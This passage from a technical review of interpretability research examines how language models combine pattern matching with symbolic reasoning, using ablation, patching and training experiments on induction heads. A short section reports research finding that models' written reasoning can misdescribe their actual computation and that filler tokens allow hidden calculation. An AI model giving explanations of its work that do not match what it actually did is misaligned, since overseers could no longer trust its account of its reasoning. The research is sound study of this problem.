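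They also found that the internal states mostly reflected associations from pretraining in roughly the first half of the layers, and mostly reflected the prompt in the second half. A model has no useful associations for an invented category, so it can reason about one correctly only if it relies on the prompt instead. If associations from the early layers sometimes persist into the later ones, this might help explain content effects. But the study covers only one fairly small model from 2023.

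### What reasoning training adds

Many recent models are trained further to write long chains of steps before they answer. This training may mainly teach them which kind of step to write next. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine such "thinking" models with their base models, the versions before this training. They sorted the sentences each thinking model wrote into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they trained a vector. Adding it to the base model's internal state makes the model more likely to continue with that kind of reasoning.

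They then built a hybrid. The base model writes the text, but where the thinking model would choose a different token, the thinking model's internal state determines which vector to add. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful attempts. On GSM8K, the largest model trained this way scored 97.2 per cent, its base model 69.5 and the hybrid 95.5, so the hybrid recovered about 94 per cent of the gap between the other two. Over three mathematics benchmarks, recovery averaged about 76 per cent for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent for four *distilled* models, which learned to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

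When the researchers chose the categories at random, recovery fell from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent in two of the models trained by reinforcement learning. With random vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model. The gains therefore depended on choosing the right kind of reasoning at the right time.

The hybrid still relies heavily on the thinking model, which determines when to intervene and which vector to use. The researchers also trained the vectors to predict that model's tokens. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models may be due to poor vectors rather than new mechanisms. The categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, are also much broader than anything a single attention head does. The study supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, but it doesn't show whether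 those abilities rest on pattern matching or on symbolic mechanisms.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing attention heads before and after training. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on written solutions added many new heads to its circuit, and most of them stayed. Reinforcement learning added fewer heads, and many of those dropped out as the reward rose and fell.

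It is less clear that the new heads do the reasoning. Removing a few of them from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, or one problem out of 30. The same kind of removal raised the score of a version with 7 billion parameters from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. The researchers found the heads by comparing typical openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine", so some heads may control the style of the answer. It is also unknown whether any of the new heads match earlier text or represent roles.

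### Whether the model uses what it writes

Written steps can connect pattern matching to symbolic reasoning only if the model uses them. A common objection is that they may not describe the computation that produced the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when its internal features showed a different method. Haiku gave this explanation after answering, but *Opening the Black Box* also describes cases where a model reaches the right answer despite a mistake in an early step.

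Extra text can help even when it has no content. In some experiments, models solved complex problems after writing only dots. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* found that filler tokens made Claude Opus 4.5 better at four-digit multiplication, whether or not the prompt mentioned them. The model can presumably use the extra positions for hidden calculations, much as the small tree model used commas to store partial paths. So an answer that depends on the presence of written text may not depend on its content.

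Difficulty probably matters a lot to whether a model relies on the steps it writes. In *Think Fast* (2026), the best models could reliably follow five or six hops without writing any steps, so they could solve the problem about pens internally and write the steps anyway. They are less able to do this with longer chains and larger products. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise argues that the causal role of written steps depends on how hard the task is.

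Written steps can connect pattern matching to symbolic reasoning even if they don't accurately describe the model's internal computation. A model may retrieve 2 × 4 = 8 from a lookup table, describe this as a calculation, and still use the written 8 in the next step. If that step multiplies by 3, an experimenter could test this by changing the 8 to 9 and checking whether the model answers 27 instead of 24. An answer of 27 would show that the model used the written result, but 24 would be ambiguous, since a capable model might have noticed the error and corrected it. The experimenter could avoid this problem by leaving the text unchanged and preventing later positions from attending to the 8. If the model then gave a wrong answer, but still answered correctly when the experimenter blocked attention to an equally long stretch of irrelevant text, the calculation probably depended on the written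 8.

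## Experiments that would tell modular from distributed organisation

Blocking attention to a written result can show that a model uses it, but not which parts of the network do the matching and which apply the rule. Four hypotheses about those parts make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Ablation | Patching | Training order | New content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Removing literal induction heads spares rules, and removing symbolic heads spares copying | Swapping a role changes answers to rule problems but not copying | Either can form first, and suppressing one spares the other | A model can fail at copying new words and still apply rules to them |
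| Chained matches | Removing literal heads hurts copying and multi-step problems | Replacing an intermediate result changes the final answer | Copying comes first, then longer and longer chains | New names work, but only if each has an earlier match |
| Matching over variables | Removing symbolic heads hurts rules; the effect on copying depends on whether the same heads do both | Swapping a role changes the answer, and swapping words with the same role doesn't | Rules come after copying if one grows out of the other | Rules work for words with no earlier match |
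| Fully shared components | Any removal that hurts one task hurts the other about as much | Patching one component affects both tasks | Both abilities improve together | Both abilities succeed or fail together |

No single column separates all four. For example, if matching over variables happens in its own heads, ablation will give the same results as for separate modules, and only the connections between the heads or how they developed during training could reveal a link. The usual tests also have flaws that can make a modular organisation look distributed or a distributed one look modular.

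### When other components compensate

Ablating a component can lower a model's performance by much less than the component normally contributes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when the layer is removed and the outputs of later layers can change as a result.

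At most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect, although we would expect it to be larger because removal should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Removing one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the drop in that logit.

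Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the contribution lost by removing the head. Possibly 30 per cent of it came from the normalisation step before the output. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector in the residual stream, and because the model divides by the vector's length, this scales up what remains. A model may therefore still perform a task after a head is removed partly for reasons unrelated to backup heads.

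Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that components step in at all. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed one in the intact model, and that ablation just releases this opposition. They tested four models on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers moved the signal in these neurons gradually from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral one (λ = 0) to that of the opposite statement (λ = −1). For 68 of 81 later directions, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

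$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If own is 1 and γ is −3, the direction contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is neutral. An experimenter who saw only these two values might conclude that the ablation had switched on a backup, even though the direction followed the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that write words for truth or falsity, so their results may not apply to most components.

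In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output during ordinary processing in five of seven model families. Ablating a layer therefore often removes both its output and the reason for the next layer's correction.

The practical lesson from Ahmad and colleagues for cross-ablation is to change both sets of heads by the same amount. Setting a head to zero or to its average changes its signal by an amount that varies between prompts, so one experiment can change the two sets by quite different amounts. It is safer to move each set in steps towards its values on a contrasting prompt and compare the resulting curves.

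Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups directly. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three main heads that write *Mary* in the *John* and *Mary* task changes the gap between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. To find such heads, the researchers remove a known set S and ask which other heads now matter more than before:

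$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here δz is the change in the model's logits when head u is removed, either after S or alone, and 𝓔 measures the size of that change. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 67 per cent, where chance is 50. When the researchers removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the figure fell to 40 per cent. The score therefore reflects which heads are missing, not just how badly the model is damaged. But it tests candidates one at a time, so two backups that can also replace each other might both look unimportant.

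Another remedy is to keep one head and switch off the others in its layer, instead of only removing heads one at a time. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to match a picture with an earlier one and copy the earlier picture's label. The strongest of the eight heads in the second layer reached 98 per cent accuracy with the other seven switched off, and the other seven reached about the same without it. Removing any one of the eight lowered accuracy by 1 point at most, so that test alone might have suggested that none of them mattered.

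### Overlap without sharing, dissociation without modules

Overlap between two sets of components depends on how many components the researcher counts. In a model with 5,120 heads, the top 2 per cent for a task is 102 heads, and two random sets of that size share about two. At 20 per cent, random sets share about 205 of 1,024 heads, or a fifth of each. This is one reason the division between subjects in the neuron survey faded as Han and colleagues included more neurons. Researchers can report the overlap at every threshold alongside the overlap expected by chance. They can also split one task's prompts in half and compare the components found with each half, which shows roughly the most overlap to expect between two different tasks. The choice of unit is harder to correct for, since results can differ between heads and subspaces, so researchers should also run a causal test, such as removing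 a subspace.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that modules exist. David Plaut made this point in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage elsewhere had the opposite effect, although no part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word. Equally severe lesions could also have quite different effects, so the result of a single lesion could be misleading.

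An invented example shows how this can happen. Component p adds 3 to the logit gap on task X and 1 on task Y, while component q adds 1 on X and 3 on Y. The model answers correctly if the gap is at least 2. Removing p makes it fail only X, and removing q makes it fail only Y. The accuracy results therefore suggest two modules, although both components contribute to both tasks. The logit gaps show this sharing, because removing p also reduces the gap on Y by a quarter. Experimenters should therefore measure logit gaps as well as accuracy, and repeat the ablation with many random subsets of each set of heads.

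### Routes that only a patch opens

Patching can change an answer through a route that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. The first differs between ABA and ABB prompts, but no later component reads it. The second strongly affects the answer but is zero on all ordinary prompts. The state is (1, 0) for ABA and (−1, 0) for ABB. An experimenter searching for a direction that flips the answer finds the diagonal between the two dimensions. Replacing the ABA state's component along this diagonal with the ABB state's component turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The answer changes because the second dimension is no longer zero, and the experimenter seems to have found where the model represents the rule.

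Swapping the whole state exposes the mistake, because it produces (−1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged. If swapping part of a state flips the answer but swapping the whole state doesn't, the route is probably artificial. A second check is to erase the information along the direction and test whether the model can still apply the rule.

Researchers can also test a method on circuits they already understand. Gong and colleagues did this with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, but such a benchmark favours methods that resemble the one used to label the heads. A measure close to the original one scored 97 per cent, slightly higher than Gong and colleagues' own. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) provides an easy way to produce known circuits for matching and copying. The input is a series of random vectors, the last of which is correlated with one earlier vector,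 and the model must output the vector that followed that earlier one. Transformers that solve the task reliably develop a previous-token head and an induction head. Researchers could validate a test of modularity by training two small networks on both copying and rules, one with separate parts for each task and one forced to use the same parts for both, and checking that the test tells them apart.

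### Removing each set of heads from each task

The most direct experiment is to remove literal and symbolic induction heads in turn and measure how well the model copies, applies one-step rules and applies multi-step rules. Repeated random tokens can test copying, and ABA and ABB problems can test one-step rules. A two-step problem could begin with a list of word pairs, such as *moss sand* and *drum lake*. In both the examples and the query, the answer would be the partner of the word the rule selects. If the rule selects *moss*, the answer would be *sand*.

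The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented to show how the analysis would work:

| Heads removed | Copying | One-step rule | Two-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads from the same layers | 96 | 93 | 76 |
| Literal induction heads | 20 | 88 | 30 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 94 | 52 | 40 |
| Both sets | 18 | 50 | 20 |

Let L be the loss compared with removing random heads. The interaction measures whether the relative importance of the two sets depends on the task:

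$$I = (L_{\mathrm{lit,copy}} - L_{\mathrm{sym,copy}}) - (L_{\mathrm{lit,rule}} - L_{\mathrm{sym,rule}})$$

In this example, I = (76 − 2) − (5 − 41) = 110 points, which favours separate modules. If both tasks used the same heads, removing the literal set might leave copying at 45 per cent and the one-step rule at 60, while removing the symbolic set might leave them at 50 and 58. The interaction would then be (51 − 46) − (33 − 35) = 7 points. A value near zero supports shared components only if the losses are large, because the interaction would also be near zero if removing either set had little effect on both tasks.

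The two-step column shows whether the sets work together. Removing the literal heads costs 46 points, removing the symbolic heads costs 36, and removing both costs 56:

$$J = L_{\mathrm{both}} - L_{\mathrm{lit}} - L_{\mathrm{sym}} = 56 - 46 - 36 = -26$$

J is negative here because many of the same problems need both sets, and the model can fail each problem only once. We would expect this if the symbolic heads choose *moss* and the literal heads then find *sand*. A positive J would mean that each set can compensate for the loss of the other. If the sets mattered for different problems, J would be close to zero. A chain such as *Ann's boss's boss*, which needs no abstract rule, would test chained matches separately. Removing literal heads should hurt performance on it, and removing symbolic heads shouldn't.

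The invented score of 52 per cent is about what we should expect from a model that has lost only the rule, since it would still choose between *moss* and *drum* and get about half of the problems right. A score near zero would suggest wider damage. When Yang and colleagues ablated their symbolic heads, the probability of the right answer fell to about zero, so that ablation may have removed more than the choice between two roles. Because the tasks have different floors, the experimenter should repeat both calculations with logit gaps.

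These experiments need several controls. Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads using 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, so that they weren't selecting heads for the effect they wanted to demonstrate. They also spared heads that ranked near the top on both scores. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) suggests another control, which is to remove the feed-forward layer next to the heads. In a 70-million-parameter model, removing the strongest induction head lowered a score for in-context copying by 1.41, but removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. This shows that a drop in copying isn't specific to attention, but it doesn't show that the head is unimportant, because a whole layer is a much larger part of the model than one head.

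Published work covers most pieces of this experiment. Yin and Steinhardt compared literal heads with function vector heads, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* compared heads that copy tokens with heads that copy meanings, and Song and colleagues removed literal heads from tasks with arbitrary symbols. None of them removed both literal and symbolic induction heads from the same model and tested that model on ABA problems.

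### Blocking one connection

Removing the literal heads cuts every path that leads from them, so worse performance on ABA problems wouldn't show that the symbolic heads had used their output. To isolate the path from literal to symbolic heads, the experimenter can run the model twice on each prompt. In the first run, the experimenter replaces the literal heads' outputs with averages and records the symbolic heads' outputs. In the second, the experimenter replaces only the symbolic heads' outputs, using the recorded ones. The symbolic heads then behave as if the literal heads were missing, while the rest of the model still receives the literal heads' output.

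If blocking the path lowers accuracy on ABA problems but leaves copying intact, the literal heads contribute to the rule through the symbolic ones. The reverse test removes the literal heads but gives the symbolic heads their normal outputs. If this restores accuracy, no other path from the literal heads matters much for the rule. If blocking the path has no effect in either direction, the two sets are unconnected while the model runs, whatever happened in training. If the two sets were mostly the same heads, the experiment would be hard to set up, but the overlap would itself be evidence for shared components.

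The symbolic heads in the experiment should include the symbol abstraction heads, because those are where literal matching most likely feeds into symbolic processing. A literal head can affect them only if it comes earlier in the network. As a control, the experimenter can block the paths from the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers as the literal heads.

Singh and colleagues did the reverse test in their two-layer model. They held the second layer's attention patterns and values fixed and removed the first layer's output. Accuracy fell from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, so by the end of training the first layer mattered almost entirely through the second. They also found that three previous-token heads supplied the induction heads in overlapping combinations. Any one of the three could bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Cutting a single connection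 in a larger model may therefore have no visible effect, so experimenters should block all the connections between two sets at once.

The closest result in pretrained models is the syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium, where Kim and colleagues traced a path from induction heads to a head that suppresses the repeated term. Applying the same method to ABA problems would be straightforward in a model for which Yang and colleagues have already identified the symbolic heads.

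### Training without induction heads

Neither experiment can show whether symbolic heads needed literal ones in order to form. A starting point is *clamping*, Singh and colleagues' method of holding chosen activations at a fixed value throughout training. When they allowed only one of the eight heads in the second layer to work, the model still learned the task, whichever head they chose, but more slowly than with all eight.

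Clamping can also supply a part instead of removing it. Singh and colleagues illustrate how the parts of an induction circuit depend on one another with three vectors that have to be learned together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The starred values are the correct ones. While a, b and c are all small, their product is tiny, so improving one of them hardly reduces the error. Learning stalls and then suddenly speeds up. If b and c are correct from the start, a improves smoothly. Similarly, the transformer's sudden jump disappeared when the researchers supplied everything but the copying step.

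An experiment could test how symbolic heads relate to induction heads by training three models on ordinary text mixed with ABA and ABB problems. One would train normally, one would have its induction heads suppressed, and one would have working induction heads from the first step. If symbolic heads develop from induction heads, they should form late or not at all in the suppressed model, and early in the model that starts with induction heads. If the two are independent, symbolic heads should form at about the same time in all three models. If they share components, suppressing one should permanently weaken the other. A fourth model, with an unrelated suppression of similar strength, would control for general damage to training.

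The results depend on how copying is suppressed. Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying, which left some matching in place. They also tried a stricter version that excluded near-repetitions, such as the same word with and without a space before it. This version excluded 52.5 per cent of the training tokens and cut accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89 per cent compared with normal training. Average accuracy on the 34 abstract tasks was 10.9 per cent, about half the normal model's. When the answers didn't appear in the examples, it was 12.8 per cent, only a little below the normal model's. Translation into English improved, while accuracy on tasks such as judging sentiment fell almost to zero. These losses might come from the missing induction heads or from the missing training signal, because the control with randomly excluded tokens was matched only to the milder version.

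Another of their results comes from a task close to ABA. The normal model repeated the first of three listed words 94.9 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the milder suppression did so only 19.1 per cent of the time. The drop could mean that simple rules about position need induction heads, or that the model identifies the right word but doesn't produce it because training has discouraged it from repeating text. To avoid this ambiguity, the experimenter should track the role in the model's internal states, for example with Li and Webb's flip rate, on problems whose answers aren't in the prompt.

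A stricter method would stop heads from attending to any token that follows an earlier copy of the current token. This would prevent literal induction but still let symbol abstraction heads attend to the earlier copy itself. The ABA problems would have to omit separators, because when the current token is a caret, the restriction would also block attention to the third words that symbolic induction heads attend to.

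Other projects have controlled induction in different ways. Şahin and colleagues describe work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters by giving some tokens more weight in training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a built-in copying head to models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. These models copy better than ordinary ones and form far fewer induction heads, so researchers could use them to test whether symbolic heads need induction heads or only the ability to copy.

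Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop, and Şahin and colleagues came close to doing so. Neither group looked for symbolic induction heads. The checkpoints of the suppressed models are public, so if those models can solve ABA problems, a first test would need no new training.

### Giving a role a new use

If a model represents roles as variables, a role it learned for copying should also work with a different operation. Suppose the examples follow the pattern *hot big cold*, where the third word is the opposite of the first, or *hot big small*, where it is the opposite of the second. The query is *north loud*. Under the first rule, the answer is *south*. The experimenter takes the difference between the two roles from ordinary ABA and ABB prompts, as Li and Webb did, and uses it to swap the role at the third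 word of each example. The answer shows what the swap carried:

| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| *quiet* | The swap carried a role that the new operation can use |
| *loud* | It carried an instruction to copy the second word |
| *south* | The new task doesn't use this representation |

For comparison, a swap estimated from the opposites task itself should produce *quiet* almost every time, and a random change of the same size should rarely do so. To distinguish role from position, the words could also carry labels, such as *x: north, y: loud*, with the labels in a different order in some queries. A role should then follow the label, while an instruction about position would not.

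A successful transfer would show that the two tasks share a code, but the code could come from one specialised module that serves both tasks or from widely shared components. We could help distinguish these possibilities by removing the heads that write the role, then testing both tasks and some unrelated ones. If the transfer fails, the tasks probably use separate mechanisms, provided that the swap estimated from the opposites task works.

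Existing swaps come close. Gurnee and colleagues' swap of *France* for *China* worked across several operations, but it moved an entity, not a role. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in ABA problems and verbal analogies, but often in different heads, so we might expect a swap between the two tasks to transfer partially at best.

To test transfer, Gonon and colleagues trained a model to match and copy random vectors, then froze its attention blocks and trained only new input and output embeddings on handwritten characters. The model quickly learned to label the characters by matching them with earlier examples. Literal matching transferred to new content, not to a new operation. The equivalent test for roles would train a network on ABA and ABB problems, freeze its attention heads and let only the feed-forward layers learn opposites. A second network, first trained only to copy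 repeated text, would go through the same freezing and retraining. If it learned opposites just as quickly, the benefit would come from general matching, with no special contribution from the roles.
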